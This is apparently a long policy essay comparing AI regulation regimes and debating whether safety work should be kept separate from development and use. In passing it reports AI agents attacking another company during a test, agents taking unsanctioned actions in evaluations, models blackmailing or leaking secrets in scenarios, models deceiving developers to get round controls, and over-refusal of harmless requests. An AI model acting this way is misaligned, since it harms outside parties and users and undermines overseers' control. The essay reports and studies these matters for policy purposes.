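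OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test in July 2026, which disproved Howard's claim that development can't do harm. His worry about power is still valid, but it applies much more to licences than to other duties. A law that makes developers test their models and report the results does not restrict who may build one. Howard was also open to requiring developers to publish information about how they trained their models, as food companies do with ingredients.

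Narayanan and Kapoor argue that countries have little reason to race each other into careless use of AI, because accidents mostly hurt the place that was careless. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never set off an arms race as nuclear weapons did. OpenAI's accident hurt a different company, which weakens the claim about where the harm falls. Nuclear power is also an awkward model for people who want few rules on development, because governments license a reactor before it starts operating.

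One of their own examples suggests that regulators of use need to know about development. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This gave away the answer in old records, but the tool was meant to warn doctors before they had recognized sepsis themselves. A hospital could discover that the tool didn't work, but finding out why required looking at how Epic had built it.

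### How electricity became safer

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in lower Manhattan in September 1882. New York's fire insurers, who would have to pay when bad wiring burned down a building, had already issued rules for electric lighting. Other insurers, cities and trade groups wrote their own rules, and by 1895 American electricians faced five competing sets. The groups behind them met the next year and agreed on a National Electrical Code, which came out in 1897. Cities and states then wrote the code into law, and inspectors checked buildings against it.

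In 1893 insurers sent a young engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair in Chicago. The following year he used insurers' money to open a laboratory in the city to test electrical products. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on American appliances. The laboratory could not ban a lamp, but an insurer or inspector could refuse to accept one that had failed its tests.

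Several safeguards protect someone who plugs in a hairdryer. The power company keeps the voltage within a set range. The wiring code specifies the thickness of the cable, and a circuit breaker cuts the supply if the circuit overheats or carries too much current. A laboratory has tested the hairdryer, and the instructions say to keep it away from the bath. In the 1960s, engineers added a device that cuts off the current in a fraction of a second if some of it starts flowing through a person. The code first required the device for swimming pools, in 1968, and later for bathrooms and kitchens. The device protects people even from a badly made hairdryer that nobody has tested.

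This history counts against the view that an enabling technology needs rules only on its uses. The wiring code and the testing laboratory dealt with electricity itself, and the engineers who ran them specialised in it. A bakery and a bank had to follow the same basic rules about cables. But no single authority was responsible for every layer. Insurers, laboratories, cities and power companies each did part of the work, and the insurers had a strong reason to pay attention to the laboratory's findings. This division of work supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for several regulators over one in charge of everything.

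Insurance helped make electricity safer because fires were common enough for insurers to count them, charge more for dangerous buildings and see whether a rule helped. Insurers could do the same with AI triage errors, which will be frequent enough to count, but could hardly do it with an engineered plague. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can put a well-founded probability on AI catastrophes because there is no record of similar events, and they contrast this with car accidents, which insurers can price. On their own account, then, this source of safety is missing for the gravest dangers of AI.

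The people who wrote electrical codes also had time. According to research that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's station opened, because factory owners had to redesign whole buildings around the new motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now old. Slow adoption also gives no protection against a model that causes harm in its developer's laboratory.

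### Where the electricity comparison fails

Brundage and Bryson, who liked the comparison between AI and electricity, wrote in 2016 that AI differs from most earlier technologies because it acts to some extent independently and unpredictably. An electric current may take an unexpected path through a damp wall, but it doesn't pursue goals or look for a way round the fuse. Laboratories can also test an electrical appliance without considering whether it behaves well only because it has recognised the test. There is now direct evidence of AI acting independently and unpredictably. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events in ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

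Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an organisation wouldn't trust a system with serious decisions until it had behaved well in less important ones. A robot that took its orders so literally that it robbed a shop to fetch paperclips would soon be sent back to its designers. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, and they point out that the people trying to catch it can examine the inside of the system. These arguments give some reassurance about deployment, but they assume that failing an early test is harmless. OpenAI's prototype did fail at an early stage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, and it damaged another company in the process.

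AI also differs from electricity in that a few developers supply a very large number of firms. Electricity had local monopolies, but a fault at one power station didn't cause the same failure in distant cities at the same time. If most of the firms that sell triage assistants build on three or four models, a weakness in one model could affect thousands of hospitals at once. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this danger with the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and cite it as a reason to oppose policies that would further reduce the number of developers. It also supports placing duties on existing developers, because checking a handful of companies is far easier than checking every hospital.

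Electric current also comes in a standard form. The maker of a hairdryer needs to know the voltage and frequency, which fit on a small label. Wang and colleagues explain why nobody can write such a label for a general model. When a system has one task, evaluators know what to measure and what inputs to expect, and others can repeat their work. For a general model, they have to measure broad abilities such as reasoning and hope the results are relevant to a task such as triage.

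Finally, a power company can disconnect its customers, who have to keep buying electricity from it. An AI developer can likewise cut off customers who use its model over the internet, but not those who have downloaded the model. Regulating an openly released model at its source therefore requires acting before the release.

Each of these differences gives the developer more responsibility than the electricity comparison suggests, which weakens the case for relying on rules on use alone. Those rules are still needed, since a hospital can give a good model to nurses who have no time to check its answers.

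To decide which of these duties need a new institution, Dafoe suggests asking what an institution must be able to do, and then whether an existing one comes close. For self-driving cars, the traffic safety agency is an obvious place to start, although it will have to learn how to test software in simulators and prepare for hackers who take over a whole fleet. Medical regulators are in a similar position with triage. No traditional agency has experience supervising a company that trains an advanced model, so governments have the most to build there.

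### The EU's two sets of duties

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both developers and the people who use AI for serious purposes. Suppose the triage firm sells its assistant to a hospital in Dublin. The company that trained the underlying model has to document it and give the triage firm enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. If the model poses a "systemic risk", the developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this kind of risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

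The triage firm has different duties because emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It must manage the risks of its product throughout the product's life and design the product so that people can oversee it. The hospital must follow the firm's instructions and assign staff with the right training to oversee the assistant.

These two sets of duties are now on different timetables. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on models on 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start the same day, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. For at least sixteen months, the Commission can fine the developer for breaking the rules on models while the main duties of the triage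 firm and the hospital have yet to begin. Medical and data protection laws still apply to the firm and the hospital. In the backfiring model, the harmful standards fell mainly on deployers, so delaying these duties is probably less dangerous than delaying the developer's would be.

Narayanan and Kapoor fairly object to the high-risk list on the grounds that risk can vary more within a field than between fields. In insurance, for example, a program that rejects claims can ruin someone, while one that turns scanned forms into text cannot. They also warn that no developer of a general model could manage the risks of every setting where people might use it. The Act mostly avoids requiring this of the developer, who has to assess the model and pass on information, while the triage firm has to manage the risks of using it for triage.

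The Act has a larger gap before models reach the market, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those that companies are still using for research or prototyping. The prototype behind most of the July attack would probably fall outside all of the Act's rules on models.

### American states and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concentrates on the developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but a hospital that uses their models has no duties under the law. SB 53 is a safety law in the narrow sense, since it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage.

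Unlike the EU's Act, SB 53 explicitly covers a developer's internal use of its own models. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks from such use and send summaries to the state's emergency office. They must also report "critical safety incidents", but it is debatable whether the July attack would count. Most of the categories involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and the remaining one covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of Californian and European incident rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to count. The warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June were of that kind.

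New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of the usual 15 days in California.

South Korea put nearly everything in a single statute, the AI Basic Act, which has been in force since 22 January 2026. Its full title refers to both the development of AI and a foundation for trust in it. Much of the text is about promoting AI, including support for research, data centres and small companies. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful systems, again with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, to assess and manage risks. Businesses that supply "high-impact" AI, for example in health care, hiring or lending, must plan for risks and provide human oversight. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with generative AI.

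| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of powerful models | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Published safety plan, incident reports, assessment of internal use | Risk assessment and management |
| Duties on businesses that apply AI to serious purposes | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | None | Yes |
| Support for the AI industry | Limited, mainly supervised trials and help for small firms | Plans for a public computing cluster | A large part of the law |
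| Main enforcer | The Commission for models, national authorities for uses | State attorney general | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Largest fine for a model developer | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |

The fines differ so much that similarly worded duties may have very different effects. For a Californian developer with annual revenue of exactly $500 million, the largest fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The Korean fine would be trivial for any company able to train a frontier model, and the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone. A company might still comply to protect its reputation or to keep selling to the government.

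The European and Korean laws also show that several institutions can enforce a single statute. Under the EU's law, the Commission supervises models and national authorities supervise uses. In Korea, the ministry that promotes the industry also enforces the main duties. People who want to "join up" safety, development and use could have either arrangement in mind.

### The pattern in twenty jurisdictions

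Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate at home. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions in this position, counting the EU as one, and looked for provisions on assessing systemic risks, testing models, prohibiting certain systems or conduct, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen had provisions on at least three of these four areas. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and the rest were in strategies, guidance and similar documents.

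Most binding duties fell on deployers, buyers, online platforms and firms that already had a regulator. Prohibitions addressed what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Korea's duty to assess risks is consistent with this because the study treats risk assessment and testing as separate areas.

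In the study, the duties appeared wherever older laws already applied, and four in five of the bodies responsible had received their mandates before general-purpose AI became an issue. This suggests that the pattern comes from existing law rather than from a decision that governments should regulate uses. A health ministry regulates hospitals because it always has, whether or not anyone has considered if hospitals are the right place to deal with a fault in a model. Several governments have set up bodies to evaluate models, but almost none of these bodies can act on what they find.

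The study is a draft based on data from 30 July 2026. Counting provisions can mislead, because a country with one strict law and thirty leaflets would look weaker than it is. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, so the study describes how countries govern AI that they mostly import.

It is uncertain whether such countries need to place their own duties on developers. Schwab and colleagues report a disagreement about how far European rules protect people elsewhere. One argument is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the full safety documents only for its European customers, since it costs little to vary paperwork. The other is that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for safety measures in the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. If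 the second argument is right, a hospital in Nairobi benefits somewhat from testing that the EU required. It would still need a way to learn the results, and European law gives it no right to ask for them.

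## What goes wrong when safety is a silo

People who want safety work joined to the rest of AI governance often say that it has become a *silo*, a group with its own members, funding and measures of success but few working links to the people whose decisions it should affect. A test that finds a fault in a model, for example, protects a hospital using that model only if somebody tells the hospital or makes the developer fix the fault.

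A specialist group becomes a silo when it doesn't hear about the decisions it is meant to affect, or when its findings can't change them. A hospital's infection-control nurses have their own training, meetings and journals, but they aren't a silo, because the laboratory sends them every worrying result and they can get a ward closed. They would become one if the results stopped arriving, or if managers could ignore their advice without giving a reason.

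### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separately the AI safety and AI ethics research communities work. They classed work on topics such as robustness, deception and loss of control as safety, and work on bias, accountability and privacy as ethics.

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or trustworthy systems. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts and discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

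Roytburg and Miller classed papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety (2,874 papers), those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics (2,959), and those that matched both as mixed (609). They labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers, then drew a network linking people who had written together. The network included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

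The network showed strong *homophily*, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Of the collaborations counted, 83.1 per cent were between members of the same community. The communities are similar in size, so the figure would be about 50 per cent if people chose co-authors without regard to field.

The figure of 83.1 per cent needs a large qualification, because 51 per cent of the authors in this supposedly divided network were mixed, meaning that they had published work matching both lists. Roytburg and Miller also report homophily of 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. These two figures combine to give 83.1 per cent only if there are just two groups, so the calculation seems to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side.

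Roytburg and Miller also looked for the people who connect the network. Two authors who have never worked together may still be linked by a chain of co-authors. The 1 per cent of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics. The top 5 per cent were on 88.1 per cent. The paper's abstract attributes this to 5 per cent of papers, but the results count authors. Roytburg and Miller then removed the best-connected authors and measured again. As a check, they repeated this with the safety and ethics labels shuffled at random.

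| Authors removed | Collaborations within one community | Chains through the top 1% | The same, with random labels | Chains through the top 5% | The same, with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 0% | 0% | 50.8% | 47.5% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that exchange between the fields is fragile and depends on a few people. But their results are nearly the same when the field labels are meaningless. Most scientific networks have a few very well-connected people, and chains between almost any two groups pass through them. The rise in homophily is better evidence that prominent authors link the two communities, since the remaining collaborations were more concentrated within each field once those authors were removed.

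Distances between researchers in the network also give a mixed picture. Of the pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers was even lower, at 15.0 per cent, so ethics is itself a scattered field.

The labels depend heavily on vocabulary. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so two papers on much the same problem could be labelled differently. The study also leaves out journals, preprints and company reports, where much safety work appears. Co-authorship doesn't show whether people learn from papers they didn't help to write. Roytburg and Miller also did not compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics, so it is hard to know whether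 83.1 per cent is unusual.

This study measures separation between safety researchers and ethics researchers, who mostly don't decide what a company releases or what a parliament enacts. Even a perfect version of it would not show that safety is cut off from those decisions, which is the kind of silo that matters most. A safety team's power to stop a launch might not depend on how many co-authors it has in ethics.

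### Defences that make another risk worse

A silo could cause harm by improving its own measure while making something else worse. *Amulet* (2025), which presents software for studying such effects, gives the example of adversarial training. This teaches a model to withstand inputs designed to fool it, but can also make the model more likely to leak its training data or treat groups of people unequally. Earlier surveys had covered defences and risks separately. *SoK* (2023), which surveys how the two interact, cites work that found it impossible to achieve both group fairness and differential privacy, a guarantee that a model reveals almost nothing about any one person's data.

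Language models have a similar problem with refusals. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that looked harmful. The correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77, where 0 means no relation and −1 means that one measure falls perfectly in line as the other rises. If a triage assistant refused to discuss overdoses, a team that counted only refusals might record a success even though the refusal delayed a patient's treatment.

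A defence may also disadvantage particular groups of people. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) cites evidence that safety training centres on English and can penalise people whose language departs from mainstream norms. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which refusals were more accurate in some languages than in others. A hospital whose patients speak six languages would want its supplier's safety testers and fairness testers to compare results.

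These interactions are real, but it is much harder to show that anyone overlooked them because of a silo. The evidence for them comes from researchers who studied several risks together. A convincing case would be a company that released a safety fix that harmed some of its users, even though another team at the company could have predicted the harm.

Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger wrote the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* in 2023, when the British government was recruiting technical experts for its new Frontier AI Taskforce. They point to older industries, saying that car engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man and that women died at higher rates as a result. They also cite pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin and which, during the Covid pandemic, often missed dangerously low levels in patients with darker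 skin.

Both cases support their argument that narrow expertise can overlook people. But the engineers were designing the products themselves, so they were not cut off from product decisions. They needed to know more about who would use the products, and they could have learned this from more varied test subjects without changing the organisation.

### Findings that stop before the decision

Suppose a tester at an AI company finds that a model underrates chest pain in women, and the company releases the model the following week. The people who approved the release may never have seen the tester's report, in which case the safety team is a silo. Or they may have read it and decided that the model's benefits were greater. Losing one argument doesn't make a safety team a silo, but a team that loses every argument fits half the definition, because its findings never change anything. Outsiders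 can rarely tell these cases apart, since the company holds the relevant documents.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that benchmark results drive release decisions, but they don't trace any particular decision. The best evidence that findings get lost is that some OpenAI staff saw warning signs before the July 2026 attack and didn't pass them on. Those warnings concerned a test rather than a release, and one company's lapse is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

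A public body that evaluates models may have no power to act on the results, as is usual in the AI middle powers. Its reports may then reach the right minister and still change nothing.

### Safety scores that measure capability

A group that chooses its own measures of success can also fool itself or others about its progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything different from general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' results on those tests. They set up the safety scores so that higher always meant safer, then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

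| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
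| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A company could therefore raise its scores on the first three benchmarks by training a more capable model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing* and found that around half of the safety benchmarks could be used this way. The last two rows are more worrying in another way, because more capable models did worse on them.

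Small choices in measurement can greatly change how closely a safety score tracks capability. A well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 per cent. One common measure, the Brier score, rewards correct answers as well as calibration, so it had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a test of general knowledge. A measure that isolates calibration had a correlation of only 0.20. The bias test BBQ also has a second set of questions, in which the facts are clear. Its designers meant these as a comparison, and results on them track capability closely (0.77), but Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind had presented them as a safety metric.

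A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. Patients benefit when a model makes fewer factual errors, whatever the reason. But safety funding may do more good on problems that greater capability doesn't solve.

Silos may not explain much of this. Ren and colleagues think people often accept work as safety research because a safety team produced it, a fault an inward-looking group might well have. But they also blame public relations and grant applications, where the problem is that safety work is too close to people with something to sell. They propose defining safety research by goals that researchers can separate from general capability. This would make the field more distinct, which is nearly the opposite of what people who complain about silos usually want.

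The models in that study are now old, and later tests give mixed results. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and says which are unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

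F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would have an F1 score of 0.69 (with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527). Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower. The models' F1 scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a standard test of general knowledge, but their ability to recognise safe records had a correlation of only 0.16 with the same test.

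AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can appear safe.

Other kinds of safety had no consistent relation to capability. In the original group of models, capability had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (0.08). More capable models were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety, but that correlation weakened to −0.16 in a larger group of 40 models.

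Individual benchmarks also give different results on whether more capable models are safer. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable models were generally safer when using computers for long tasks. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of chat models. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 had a slightly lower average score for avoiding harm than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

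One reason for the disagreement is that these tests measure several different things as "safety". Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying factor explained 47 per cent of the variation between models on their eight benchmarks, while three explained 77 per cent: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and avoiding harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. A hospital that compares models by a single safety score could therefore choose one that reliably refuses dangerous requests but repeats medical myths.

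### Safety and security under separate management

Separate groups may also write rules that overlap, conflict or leave gaps. The longest-running example is the split between *safety*, which in many industries means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and *security*, which means protecting the system from attackers. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that AI needs both and that people often forget one of them.

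A safety engineer usually estimates how often each fault will occur and tries to reduce the expected damage, while a security engineer assumes that an opponent will look for the worst fault and use it. If a fault occurs by accident once in a million uses, a safety engineer may reasonably leave it alone, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it every time.

Safety work can overlook security, as happened with American medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration already required manufacturers to manage the risks of their products, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure that they considered cybersecurity. In 2022 Congress made this a legal requirement. AI developers have also overlooked security. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them about attacks on AI.

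Neither example makes a good case for merging. The agency was already responsible for the whole device, yet its general risk framework left security out until somebody named it. Qi and colleagues warn that treating safety and security as the same thing can cause people to neglect one, and recommend stating both objectives explicitly.

Governments have long negotiated about nuclear safety and security separately, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has suggested that the two communities would benefit from working together more. But the separation helped efforts to reduce the risks of nuclear weapons. American officials could often share safety methods with other countries, while sharing security methods might have exposed vulnerabilities in American systems. They had to explain the distinction carefully, because Chinese and Russian each use one word for both ideas.

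These are mostly examples of gaps, and none is evidence of duplicated or conflicting rules for AI. Conflicts are easy to imagine, though. An accident investigator might want a hospital to keep everything nurses type into a triage assistant, while a security officer might want it to delete those records to prevent theft.

Aviation has had a real conflict of this kind. After the September 2001 attacks, regulators required stronger cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. A joint committee might have noticed the danger earlier, but it would still have had to choose between a door the crew could always open and one that a hijacker could not open.

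### What separation is good for

The usual reply to complaints about silos is that the groups are separate because they do different work. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes three fields as siloed, but its history of them gives good reasons for much of the separation. AI safety grew out of a fear of extinction and relies on forecasting and on methods for giving machines the right goals. Research on fairness responds to unequal treatment by systems already in use. The third field, which studies machines that work alongside people, tries to prevent physical accidents and uses mathematics from control engineering. For example, a proof that a self-driving car can always brake in time does not help someone who was refused a loan by a biased program.

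Andrus and colleagues would not merge the fields, but they want graduate students to get practical experience of public problems while learning their technical specialty, so that the students can recognise what their methods leave out.

Some of the separation also comes from disagreements that working together wouldn't settle. Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint from the ethics side that work on extinction risk takes money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. People on the safety side complain that calls for justice are often too vague for engineers to build into a model. A merged team with one budget would still have to choose between these priorities, and the losing side might have less freedom than before.

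Merging teams could also weaken specialist expertise. Qi and colleagues cite research on image classifiers in which a defence that attackers had beaten still helped the classifier cope with ordinary distortions. A team focused mainly on security might discard such a defence because a determined attacker could get past it, and so cause more accidents. The worry is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured what happens to expertise when an AI organisation merges its teams, so the evidence for it is no better than much of the evidence against silos.

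Roytburg and Miller mostly propose links between the fields. They suggest conference sessions that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, which would produce more joint papers but might not lead the two groups to combine their ideas. Their proposal for a benchmark that tests both fairness and resistance to jailbreaks is more promising. If its designers reported the two results separately, it could reveal defences that improve one but worsen the other.

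### Which harms are established

Good evidence shows that defences can worsen other risks and that some well-known safety benchmarks mostly track capability. The medical-device case shows that a safety regime can neglect security. None of this establishes that a silo caused these problems, and in the medical-device case a single agency was responsible for both safety and security.

Safety findings could be lost before a release, and OpenAI's failure to pass on warnings during testing makes this more plausible, but this report has no documented case of a release that went ahead because a finding was not passed on. Duplicated or conflicting AI rules are also a reasonable worry, but there is even less evidence for this problem.

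The harms with the best evidence are fairly easy to remedy. Testers can check a new defence for its effects on other risks and report how closely a safety score correlates with capability, and regulators can name security explicitly in their rules. Separate teams can do all of this, provided somebody is responsible for passing on the results and somebody else has to respond to them.

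## The case for keeping safety separate

The main objection to having one agency handle AI safety, development and use is that its duties could conflict, even though everybody who needed a safety finding would work in the same organisation. Governments have often given one body a *dual mandate*, a duty both to promote an activity and to police its safety. Critics think such bodies usually put promotion first, because ministers can see its results but can't see the accidents that policing prevents.

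### One agency with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. They begin with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't cover. In the model, this can happen even if the tests are accurate and the teachers like their work, because a teacher who spends an hour on something else gives up the bonus that an hour of drilling would have earned.

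Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. The best reward for the measured task then depends on this amount:

B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ is the benefit of slightly more work on the measured task, B₂ is the benefit of slightly more work on the unmeasured task, and d is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. The employer sets the reward for measured work by dividing (B₁ − dB₂) by a number that grows as the measurements get noisier. If d is 0.5 and the unmeasured work is more than twice as valuable as the measured work, rewarding the measured task does more harm than good. In an extreme case, a builder's speed can be measured but his care can't, and a house built without care is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the owner should then pay a fixed price, with no bonus for finishing early.

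As an example with invented figures, suppose a health ministry sets up an agency of ten teams to spread an AI triage assistant through hospitals and to prevent accidents with it. Each team that works on adoption gets the assistant into ten hospitals, and each hospital saves £1 million a year in staff time. If no team works on safety, accidents cost each hospital £1.5 million a year. Each safety team cuts that cost by £0.2 million at every hospital, because all the hospitals can use its findings.

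| Arrangement | Adoption teams | Safety teams | Hospitals | Accident cost per hospital | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, best split | 4 | 6 | 40 | £0.3m | £28m |
| One agency, judged on adoption | 10 | 0 | 100 | £1.5m | −£50m |
| Two agencies, hospitals act on all safety findings | 4, doing the work of 5 | 6 | 50 | £0.3m | £35m |
| Two agencies, hospitals act on half of them | 4, doing the work of 5 | 6 | 50 | £0.9m | £5m |

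A minister who judged success by counting hospitals would think the agency in the second row two and a half times as successful as the one in the first. With two agencies, she can set the adoption agency a demanding target without drawing anyone away from safety. The table assumes that this target makes the adoption agency's four teams work a quarter harder. But the last row shows that unless hospitals act on about 88 per cent of what the safety agency finds, the public would be better off with a single agency that split its time well.

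The ministry and insurers could count triage accidents, but catastrophes are too rare to count in the same way. Suppose good safety work cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without one would be 90 per cent for an agency that did the work and 82 per cent for an agency that did nothing. After a decade, the minister could hardly tell which agency had done the work. The theory therefore applies most strongly to AI safety in the narrow sense.

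Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask how an employer should divide many small tasks between two workers. They find that each task should have one person responsible for it, and that one worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure while the other gets the rest. This is close to a formal argument for a separate safety agency, but in the model a single agency can also work in two cases. The ministry could stop setting adoption targets, like the owner who pays the builder a fixed price. Or d could be negative, meaning that work on one task makes the other easier, which people who want a merged agency are in effect assuming. For example, officials who install triage assistants all day may get better at spotting what goes wrong with them, in which case rewarding adoption would also help safety.

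Some tasks also can't be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a factory worker who can always work faster by taking less care. The official who decides how fast a hospital switches to the assistant faces much the same tradeoff, whichever agency employs her. The model fits government only loosely, since civil servants don't get a bonus for each hospital that switches. Budgets, promotions and a minister's praise would have to serve as the incentives instead.

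### Three American regulators with two duties

A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage nuclear power and to license reactors. Public hearings in 1972 revealed that some of the commission's own researchers doubted whether the emergency cooling systems would work. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission, gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and moved research and promotion elsewhere. Congress stated in the Act that separating licensing from the commission's other work was in the public interest, but it was also responding to the 1973 oil embargo and wanted one agency to run research on every kind of energy.

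This split is the fairest of the three tests because no accident forced it. Four years after the NRC opened, about half the core of a reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. It also found that in September 1977 a valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, where the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling, as the operators in Pennsylvania later did. The NRC and the reactor's manufacturer both investigated the Ohio incident, but neither told other plants what their operators should do in that situation. Legal independence evidently didn't change the regulator's habits very quickly or make it pass on what it knew. It is impossible to tell from one major accident whether the split made reactors safer.

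From 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote civil aviation. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics accused the FAA of being too lenient with the fast-growing airline. Congress removed the promotional duty that October. But the members who settled the final text wrote in their report that they didn't intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions. They wanted to address a public perception that promotion and safety conflicted.

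American flying became much safer over the next decade, although the change of wording is unlikely to be the cause. The FAA partly credits a joint team of officials, airlines, manufacturers and unions that began studying accident data in the late 1990s. It reports that the team's work, along with new aircraft and rules, cut the risk of death on commercial flights by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners then crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the FAA's own technical experts. The FAA had lost its promotional duty more than twenty years earlier, but it relied on Boeing's employees for much of its aircraft certification work. A regulator can evidently become too close to an industry even without a legal duty to promote it.

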